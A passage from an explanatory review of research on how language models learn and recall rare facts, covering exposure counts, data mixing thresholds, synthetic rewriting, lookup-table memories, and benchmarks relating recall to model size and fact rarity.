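- The version with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion.

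A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens was no better at learning a new fact than one trained on 170 billion. Larger models did learn new facts better, and this result matters most for rare facts because it means that τ falls as models grow.

Some of the training a model needs to learn facts is needed only once. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed a small model as it learned artificial biographies. The model quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common, then reached a long plateau during which it learned nothing about any individual. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the model was forming the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the place in the sentence where the answer belongs. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns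 copied from a later stage, the plateau disappeared.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later left the model with more knowledge in total. Learning common facts seems to help a model learn rare ones by building the recall mechanism that both use. A large model trained on ordinary text presumably builds this mechanism early, which may be another reason it needs fewer exposures than a small model that starts from nothing.

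Learning new facts can make a model forget old ones. Lu and colleagues trained a model on the longitudes of companies and then on book authors, and its recall of the longitudes fell from 21% to zero. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar collapse within a few hundred steps of training on new people, and mixing in some of the old biographies prevented only part of the damage. This makes it risky to add rare facts in a short burst after pretraining. Doing so can also lead to more false answers. In Zucchet's experiments, as the model learned about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident answers about people it had never seen.

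### Sudden thresholds in mixed text

Real training text is mostly web pages, and only a small share comes from sources dense in facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on artificial biographies mixed with web text in different proportions.

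Recall rose abruptly as biographies made up more of the training text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but got 80% of the answers right at 40%. With the mixture held fixed, models recalled almost nothing until they reached a certain size, above which they recalled most of the biographies.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 512 billion tokens, a fifth of them from 320,000 biographies. Each person appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model's recall was still close to zero. If each biography held as much information as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's, the whole set came to about 15 million bits, which should have fitted easily at 2 bits per parameter.

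Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for room. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours whatever reduces loss most per bit of storage. A bit spent on a fact pays off only when the fact comes up, and its value is therefore proportional to the fact's frequency. The alternative is to spend the bit on predicting web text slightly better. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^-a, the value of one more bit there falls as M^-(1+a). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds that value, which gives

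threshold frequency ∝ M^-(1+a)

The quantization model's frontier follows the same formula, with α in place of a. But α describes the frequencies of the facts, while a describes how slowly the model improves on everything else.

To test the formula, they mixed 10,000 biographies into web text, with the biographies appearing at a wide range of frequencies and making up 1% of the mixture. The threshold frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.15. They had predicted 1.28 from the loss curve. At the measured exponent, a model with ten times the parameters learns facts about 14 times rarer.

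As in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the thresholds were sharp because the biographies were all about equally common. Facts in real text vary in frequency and difficulty, so recall of them should rise more smoothly.

### Which cost limits current models?

The answer probably depends on how much text a model was trained on relative to its size. The 70-million-parameter model above was trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter. It saw the biographies many times but didn't learn them because other text competed for its limited capacity. Small commercial models are in a similar position. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

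A model with a trillion parameters would get only 15 tokens per parameter from the same 15 trillion tokens of text. Suppose each statement of a fact takes just ten tokens. Stating 40 billion facts 1,000 times each would then take 400 trillion tokens, about 27 times the size of the training set. Even stating each fact 100 times would take 40 trillion tokens, which is more than the whole training set.

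Real text also consists mostly of statements about common facts. In the earlier invented world of ten million facts, with α at 0.24, only about 440,000 facts get at least 100 exposures, and about 70,000 get at least 1,000. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 22 million parameters could store all 440,000.

For the largest models, then, the number of exposures probably limits the learning of rare facts more than storage capacity does. Extra parameters still help, because a larger model learns more from each exposure, but developers can't judge what a model knows from its storage capacity alone. They may also be able to make rare facts easier to learn by changing the training text instead of enlarging the model.

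Lu and colleagues found that models of at most 0.5 billion parameters memorised almost nothing in fewer than about 35 epochs. A model thousands of times larger may need far fewer exposures, so thresholds of 100 or even 35 may not apply to it.

### Stating rare facts more often

The simplest change is to label good sources. In the experiment where other people's biographies cut capacity 20-fold, Allen-Zhu and Li added a special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article. The model learned by itself that the token marked text worth remembering. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and at 300 exposures the model stored as much as it had from 100 exposures without the filler biographies.

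Developers can also repeat facts in a shorter form. Gu and colleagues supplemented Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people with short lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. When the added lines had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

They also found that a model can learn more facts when developers remove some from its training data. The 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies got about 40% of the answers right when trained on a random 56% of them, because each remaining person appeared more often. When the researchers kept 62.5%, the model again recalled almost nothing. To use this method, developers must choose which facts to leave out.

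Rewriting avoids this choice by producing more text about every document. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) used GPT-4 to turn 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million tokens of new text about the same material. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on this text then answered questions without access to the originals. Its accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the synthetic text. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the training gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have had from reading the originals while answering. Plain rephrasing soon stopped helping, so the new text had to present the material from different angles.

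In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models come up with their own ways of studying a document, then trained them on the resulting text. A model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 66% of a set of short factual questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary training on the same documents. On questions about companies' financial reports, it reached 26%, up from 10%. However, the researchers knew which documents the questions came from and had the model study those, whereas a developer has to prepare for questions about anything.

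The first rewriting method produced 350 tokens for every original one. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 6 billion tokens, so expanding it at the same rate would give about 2 trillion tokens. That is a large but manageable addition to a training set of 15 trillion. Expanding the whole training set would give more than 5,000 trillion tokens, which is far too many to be practical, so rewriting can only be used on selected collections.

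It also depends on the rewriting model getting the facts right. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography. The model added irrelevant details, some of them invented, and larger models trained on these versions stored slightly less. An invented detail about an obscure person is especially harmful because few other pages would contradict it.

### Repeating a fact too often

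Exposures can also be excessive. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, inserted 28,000 Wikidata facts into 58 billion tokens of web text, repeating each one between 10 and 10,000 times. They trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Recall rose with repetition, reached a peak and then collapsed, until the models did worse than ones that had never seen the facts. The researchers fitted the curve

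P(F) = a × F^b × e^(−cF)

where P is recall, F is the number of repeats, and a, b and c are constants for each model. Recall first grows as a power of F, but the exponential eventually takes over. The peak is at F = b/c, where the two effects balance.

Larger models peaked at fewer repeats, so a number that suits a small model may be too many for a large one. Training on more text moved the peak to more repeats. Lv and colleagues fitted a second formula to these peaks so that a developer can find the best number of repeats on small models and extrapolate to a large one.

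It is less clear why recall collapsed. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated facts 1,000 times without a collapse, but they usually changed the wording each time, while Lv and colleagues used one fixed sentence per fact in their main experiments. The models may have overfit to that sentence and so handled questions badly. Lv and colleagues found little difference between one wording and many, but they compared them only at 100 repeats, which doesn't rule out this explanation. Until someone repeats the test at higher counts, the collapse is a good reason to avoid thousands of identical copies but only weak evidence against varied rewriting.

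### Lookup tables inside the model

Rewriting training text exposes the model to each fact more often, but the model then needs room to store the extra facts it learns. In an ordinary model, more room also means more computation, because every parameter is used to process every token. A lookup memory adds room without a proportional increase in computation. It is a very large table added to the network, and the model reads only a few of its rows for each token.

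The idea dates back to at least 2019, when *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* gave each row a key and had the network search for the keys closest to what it was processing. To keep the search fast, the paper built each key from one entry in each of two short lists, so two lists of 1,000 entries could address a million rows. A 12-layer model with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer model without one and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) extended the approach to several million rows.

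Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), replaces the search with a fixed formula. The formula converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers, so the same short phrase always leads to the same rows. A gate then compares the contents of those rows with the rest of the context and suppresses anything that doesn't fit. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate tends to open on names and set phrases, as one would expect if the table holds knowledge about particular things.

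DeepSeek first tested Engram in a model with 27 billion parameters, replacing some of its experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters, and then in a version with a table of 18.5 billion and the same amount of computation. By September 2026 it was using much larger tables, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its tables. If each of these parameters can store 2 bits, as ordinary weights can, the tables have room for about 8 billion facts of 50 bits each. This estimate is very uncertain because the 2-bit figure comes from networks without such tables.

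The tables are also cheap to store because they can be kept in ordinary computer memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can compute in advance which rows it will need and fetch them while the processor is still computing earlier layers. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes having several machines share one pool of cheaper memory.

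DeepSeek's current tables use phrases of two to four tokens to find facts, but the name of an obscure museum may be longer. Different phrases can also share a row, although each phrase uses eight rows, so two phrases are unlikely to share all of them. *MoME* (2026) addresses a related problem, that one token can have several meanings, by giving each token several slots and using the context to choose among them.

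The tables do less to reduce the number of exposures a fact needs. A row changes only when training text contains a phrase that leads to it, so the rows for Tadekho Hill are updated no more often than the hill is mentioned. Those rows may retain information for longer, because text about other subjects mostly updates other rows. This could slow the fading that Chang and colleagues observed in ordinary weights. If so, lookup tables would reduce both the number of exposures a rare fact needs and the resources needed to store it. Otherwise, developers who add them will still have to rewrite the pages that mention the hill.

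## How does recall depend on a fact's rarity and a model's size?

Experiments with invented people show what small models need in order to learn a fact. Researchers test recall in larger models by asking about real facts and comparing the answers with estimates of how often each fact appears in text.

### Early measurements

Kandpal and colleagues came closest to counting exposures directly. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They also read 300 documents found this way for various questions. A third contained the full answer and another 27% contained something relevant, so the counts overstate the number of exposures.

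BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The number of documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy poorly, and did not predict it at all for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

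People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the rarest questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

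For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line suggests that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction puts the size needed for competitive accuracy at 10^15. These estimates differ a thousandfold, so such a long extrapolation is not a reliable guide to the size needed.

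Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a fact's rarity by monthly visits to its subject's Wikipedia page instead of by document counts. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, got 35% right overall. On the 4,000 questions about the least visited subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15%, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Nearly all the gain from size was on questions about popular subjects, and they concluded that models of any practical size would still do poorly on obscure ones.

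Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, often because its name hinted at the answer. Such guesses raise the scores of small models and can hide what larger ones have learned. Gu and colleagues later used PopQA to find how popular a subject had to be for a model to reach 60% accuracy. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though at a different rate in each. Larger models could therefore generally answer questions about less popular subjects, though the rarest questions were still too hard for them.

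*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. It ranks the items in each category by popularity and divides them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The least popular group, the tail, contains more than 99.9% of all films. The table shows the percentage of questions in each group that two models answered correctly and incorrectly. Both models could also reply "unsure".

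| Group | GPT-4, correct / wrong | Llama 2 70B, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 40 / 23 | 16 / 30 |
| Torso | 33 / 20 | 13 / 33 |
| Tail | 19 / 16 | 6 / 39 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 both knew less about rarer subjects, but only Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about them. GPT-4 gave fewer because it left 65% of the questions about rare (tail) subjects unanswered, compared with 36% of those about popular (head) subjects.

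All of these models are long superseded, but newer ones show the same decline. According to *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 for factual accuracy when it wrote about well-known rivers, disasters and cars, and 0.50–0.63 on obscure ones. The scores of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, fell by about half. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) repeated the count of mentions in training text for models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that frequency still predicted accuracy. Both the total mentions of a subject and the mentions of the particular name in the question mattered. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation but gave the wrong one for Jack Back, another name for the same person.

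A model that can choose what to say may leave out rare facts instead of getting them wrong. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 39% of the facts about the best-documented subjects and 24% of those about the least documented. The share of its statements that were correct fell much less, from 79% to 76%.

### Training on a knowledge graph

Popular subjects differ from obscure ones in many ways besides exposure, so most of these comparisons can't establish cause. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled exposure directly. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. Each of these triples appeared once per epoch, so the number of epochs equaled the number of exposures.

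Larger models made fewer errors on the facts they had seen, and so did models that trained for longer. Models needed at least 20 epochs to get close to the minimum errors for their size. With size and epochs fixed, training on ten times as many facts led to more errors, because each extra fact was one more thing to memorise. This differs from the usual pattern, in which more text improves a model.

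The largest model trained for up to 200 epochs on about 6.5 million triples and was still wrong on about 5% of them. Always choosing the most probable answer, instead of sampling among likely ones, reduced this to 1.5%. The model had about 250 parameters per triple. Lu and colleagues' estimate for Wikidata implies 67 per fact, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. Reaching the 5% error rate required models about ten times larger than the Chinchilla law recommends for that much text.

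Every model tested was wrong at least half the time on facts missing from its training data, and long training eventually raised that error rate. Larger models made fewer errors, but separate detectors trained to spot false answers were worse at catching the errors that remained.

These results are evidence that size and repetition both affect recall. However, the models had no way to abstain, and all the triples were about equally common. We need a study that varies both rarity and size to see how they combine.

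### A formula for scholarly references

Smith and colleagues published such a study in May 2026. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad to narrow. For example, one set of four topics starts with "education", which has 5.9 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, and narrows to "girls education", "school dropout" and finally "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. The number of works is a proxy for how often the training text covers the topic.

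The models produced 8,913 references. A grading service called SourceVerify looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the published record. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradictions lowered it. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

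The researchers fitted a formula to the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. These models came from four families and had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The table gives the qualities that the formula predicts.

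| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion | Size needed for a quality of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 44 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 180 billion |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 770 billion |

In the last column, the frontier is a quality of 0.5. A model needs about four times as many parameters to reach that quality on a topic that is 100 times rarer.

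The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05. In the formula, a gap that large corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size. Even within the Llama family, two models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. Training choices can therefore matter as much as a large increase in parameters.

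Mixture-of-experts models followed a similar trend when the researchers counted total parameters, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with an idea called superposition. Suppose a model represents each concept as an arrow in a space of N dimensions. At most N arrows can all be at right angles to each other, so if the model has more concepts than dimensions, some arrows must overlap. When the model looks up one concept, the overlapping ones add noise. Two random arrows typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less noise.

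Training strengthens the signal of a concept each time the concept comes up. If that strength grows as a power of the concept's frequency f, the model recalls the concept when

f^b > 1/√N

where b is a constant. Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on a weighted sum of log f and log N. If N grows as a power of the parameter count, and f as a power of the number of works on a topic, the result is a weighted sum of log P and log S, just as in the fitted formula. The S-shaped curve is an extra assumption, which the researchers chose because it keeps quality between 0 and 1.

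The account is plausible, but the data don't rule out others. With the simplest constants and a tail exponent of 0.24, it implies that the number of concepts a model can recall grows as P^0.40. Ten times the parameters would give 2.5 times as many concepts, whereas the quantization model predicts ten times as many. Other constants would remove the disagreement, but Smith and colleagues could not measure them separately, so the formula is better evidence of how recall changes than of why it changes.

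### Floor, ramp and ceiling

Where recall is lowest, models produce formulaic references. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

In the middle, quality rises almost linearly with the logarithm of size. The kinds of errors also change, and a model may recall a real paper but give the wrong year or co-author. Among the Llama 3.1 models, SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model, 63% from the 70-billion-parameter model and 72% from the 405-billion-parameter model. The share it could not confirm at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%.

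The curve levels off at the top. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, reached 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The researchers estimate that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score as high on the second topic as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on the first.

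An S-shaped curve also helps explain why early forecasts were so pessimistic. Small models are near the bottom of the curve, where recall of rare facts improves slowly with size, so a straight line through their scores misses the faster improvement in the middle. A forecast that extended the middle stretch indefinitely would be too optimistic, because progress slows again near the top.

Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell 2.2-fold for each tenfold increase in size. This evidence is useful because it compares individual papers, whereas the formula compares whole topics. The limit of what the models could recall may have shifted more than the median did, since models choose which papers to list and probably favour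 famous ones.

### How much rarity does size buy?

The formula implies that a model with ten times the parameters can do as well on a topic about 1,600 times rarer. The tenfold increase adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets. Quality then stays the same if the topic term falls by 1.48, which happens when log10 S falls by 1.48/0.46, or 3.2.

This number is much less certain than it looks, because it is ten raised to the ratio of two coefficients, so small changes in either one change it a lot. The published standard errors alone give a range of roughly 750 to 3,600, and they are too small because they treat results from the same model or topic as independent. When Smith and colleagues scored only whether the title belonged to a real paper, the coefficients became 2.08 and 0.52, which gives a factor of 10,000.

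The figure is also far higher than the factor of 14 that Gu and colleagues measured in controlled runs, or the factor of 17 that the quantization model gives for a tail exponent of 0.24.

Most of the difference probably comes from counting topics instead of facts. In a field with 1,600 times as many papers, mentions are spread over many more papers, so each one is mentioned less than 1,600 times as often. If the exposure count of a typical reference grew as S^0.36, references in a topic 1,600 times rarer would be only about 14 times rarer, and the two results would agree. No one has measured that exponent, but Smith and colleagues also expect it to be below 1. For a single fact, such as the founding year of a town, 14 is the safer figure.

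### How far to trust the formula

The study covers only one kind of fact, bibliographic references. They follow a fixed format, and other papers repeat them, so they may be unusually common in training text. A model can also earn partial credit for a plausible journal or year. The coefficients could be quite different for birthplaces or founding dates.

The models also chose which references to give. A model needs to recall ten of the catalogue's 1.2 million works on climate change, but ten of its 32, nearly a third, on preventing school dropout in rural areas. This difference alone could lower the quality of references on narrow topics, even if every paper were equally well known. Li's tiered questions avoid this problem because each asks for one particular fact.

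The models were told to give ten references and no commentary, so they had little opportunity to admit ignorance. The scores therefore measure what the models could recall, but are weak evidence of how often they would give false references if they could decline.

The study is also correlational. Larger models often have better training data, and the researchers could not vary size and data separately. Comparing models within a family reduces this problem, and within families a straight line fits the relationship between size and quality well, with an R² of 0.74 to 0.94. But two of the four families had only three sizes, too few to test the shape of a curve.

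Smith is also a co-founder of SourceVerify and has a financial interest in its success. The other four authors compared its grades with those of human reviewers, excluding Smith's own ratings, and the grades agreed 94% of the time. All 17 disagreements were real papers that the service had failed to confirm, so its mistakes make the models look slightly worse than they are. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, it would also exaggerate the effect of rarity, but the results on titles alone suggest that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the details of the grading.

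The evidence that larger models recall rarer facts is strong, because it comes from controlled training experiments as well as from tests of many real models. Estimates of exactly how much larger a model must be to recall rarer facts are weak evidence for any forecast.

### Competition from more common facts

Besides exposure count and model size, recall of a fact depends on other facts that resemble it. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it answered Chuck Palahniuk. The author was Stuart Woods, but Palahniuk later wrote a much better-known novel with the same title.

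Zhang, Li and colleagues call this overshadowing, meaning that part of a question matches something common so strongly that the model neglects the rest (*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2024). In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), they give the example of a Qwen model that named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning, because "machine learning" had outweighed "African" in the question.

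To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements. The statements in each pair shared most of their wording but ended differently, much as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" do. One statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then measured how often a model gave the common ending when the prompt called for the rare one, relative to how often it recalled the common statement correctly.

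This error rate rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the ratio between the two frequencies. It also rose with the length of the shared wording. GPT-4o showed a similar weakness when asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. It answered that the cat had no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when the question also described the rest of the thought experiment.

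How often a fact appears in training text therefore isn't enough to predict whether a model will recall it. A model may fail to recall a fact stated 1,000 times if a similar one is stated 100,000 times, yet recall a rarer fact that has no close competitor. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a related bias in multiple-choice tests, where 22 models favoured the more popular answers.

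Adding more text of the same kind could help the model learn the rarer of two facts, but it would not change their relative frequency, because both would appear more often. Adding rewritten versions of pages about the rarer fact would help more, since it would increase both that fact's count and its relative frequency.

Zhang and colleagues also found that common statements overshadowed rare ones more in larger models. If this held in general, scaling would make some errors more frequent, although larger models did better on the knowledge graph and the scholarly references. The experiment trained models on small sets of random tokens designed to compete, and its error rate measures only one kind of mistake. A larger model could make that mistake more often and still get more rare facts right overall. Until someone tests the effect in ordinary pretraining, it is weak evidence against scaling.

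Some overshadowed answers can be recovered without further training. The researchers removed the neglected word from a question, compared the model's predictions with and without it, and favoured the answers that the word made more likely. On one set of questions about times, this raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41% to 65%.

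## How far into the tail do the largest current models reach?

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Li asked each model the same questions about particular facts, which helps show how far the largest models reach. Li later revised the paper in response to outside criticism.

### How six models set the tiers

Li began with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Li generated 401 of them with GPT-5, but about 82% of those were easy, whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the harder questions came from outside sources. Wikidata supplied 557 questions, and catalogues of research papers supplied 345 about computer scientists. A full answer to one of these gives the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so guessing a popular field isn't enough for full marks.

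Li then sorted the questions by how six "landmark" models answered them. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark gets it right and the third does not. Questions that no landmark gets right make up tier 7. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually means the question is ambiguous.

A correct answer scores 1, and an answer that gives only the researcher's field, without supporting detail, scores 0.5. Wrong answers and refusals score 0. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores, so every tier has the same weight.

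Counting a refusal as not knowing the answer may make cautious models look less knowledgeable than they are. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%.

### What ten times the parameters buys

To relate accuracy to size, Li used 93 open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the best-fitting line is

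accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10 N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Ten times the parameters adds 15.9 percentage points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91), a much closer fit than the 60% for scholarly references.

The gain varies widely between tiers.

| Tier | Landmark that sets it | Gain from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7 points |
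| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

Accuracy on each tier follows its own S-shaped curve as models get larger. Even small models know most of tier 1, so larger ones have little left to gain. Open models learn tiers 3 to 5 as they grow from a few billion parameters to a trillion. On tiers 6 and 7, most open models are still near the bottom of the curve. The average of the seven curves, each further to the right than the last, looks like a straight line.

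For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explains 67% of the variation in accuracy and the active count only 41%. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two counts, according to *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an independent check of Li's work. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range limits how much variation the active count can explain. When Sturb and LawrenceC compared errors in predicted size instead, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. They still agree that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters knows about as much as an ordinary model of that size.

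### A line that the tiers partly create

The straight line comes in large part from how Li built the test. Under the sorting rule, a landmark model gets everything right in its own tier and the easier ones, and everything wrong in the harder ones. The five open landmarks should therefore score about 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 5/7. Each is on average about seven times as large as the one before, so those five scores alone lie close to a straight line that rises about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. If each landmark had been 20 times as large as the one before, the slope would have been about 11 points.

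Li attributes the line to Zipf's law, arguing that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically. Under a power law, however, that number grows as a power of the cutoff, as the quantization model assumes. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of size here because each tier spans roughly the same multiple of difficulty and all tiers count equally. We therefore can't infer from the 15.9-point figure how many more facts a larger model knows, or how many more of people's questions it could answer.

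Other companies' models also fall near the same line, which the method doesn't guarantee. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two. Sturb and LawrenceC found a slope of about 15 points for both small and large models, and for both ordinary models and mixtures of experts.

Better evidence comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, which weren't sorted by the size of the models that could answer them. Among the ten open models with suitable published results, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that the close link between size and recall isn't just a product of Li's tiers.

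The line is least certain for the largest models, because its upper end is based only on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and two versions of Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion each. The line must also flatten eventually, since no model can score above 100%. If GPT-5.5 answered every question in the first six tiers correctly but stayed at 20% on the seventh, its overall score would rise only from 83% to 89%, and any further progress would have to come from tier 7.

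### The hardest tier

The median model answers about 8% of the tier 7 questions correctly, and the best models only 22–28%. These facts are obscure, but not extremely so. The computer scientists in this tier have a median of 325 citations, compared with 6,859 in tier 3.

Some correct answers are probably guesses, since a model may be able to infer a mountain's country from its name. Li also identified nine questions that are too easy for the tier, including one about a researcher whom 64% of the models recognised. Both problems make the scores too high.

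Faulty questions have the opposite effect. Tier 7 contains every question that no landmark got right, including those with a wrong official answer. When Li corrected the answers to five questions, all five moved from tier 7 down to tier 5. Sturb and LawrenceC found that a quarter of the tier's questions about researchers were ambiguous because at least two well-cited people shared the name. Li has since removed 89 doubtful questions from the whole set, but answers about very obscure things are hard to check. The true share of tier 7 facts that the best models know could be somewhat above or below the reported range.

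Tier 7's gain of 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters is not a reliable guide to future models. Open models also gain little on tier 6, only 8 points from ten times the parameters. Yet GPT-5 got 44% of tier 6 right, and GPT-5.5, released less than a year later, got 67%. By the definition used here, OpenAI's frontier crossed tier 6 between those two models. Tier 7 may do the same once models are large enough, but we can't tell from the data how large that is.

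### What the independent check changed

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the sizes of their models, so we can't see how much of this progress came from size. Li tried to estimate the sizes by working backwards from a model's accuracy to its number of parameters. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online.

That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so many had negative scores on the hard tiers. According to the paper, those scores were left negative, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised them to zero. This "flooring" raised the average score of the smallest models from about −0.39 to 0.05 and changed the scores of large ones much less. It made accuracy appear to rise more slowly with size, so a high score seemed to require an enormous model.

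Sturb and LawrenceC removed the flooring, along with 131 questions (9.4% of the total) that they judged ambiguous or wrong. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from about 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They take the new figure as a sign of how much the method's choices matter, and don't regard it as the right answer either.

Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Different combinations of reasonable settings gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, and Li conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes flooring irrelevant, and gives its estimates as ranges. The range for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, is too wide to show whether the model knows more because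 it is larger or because OpenAI trained it better.

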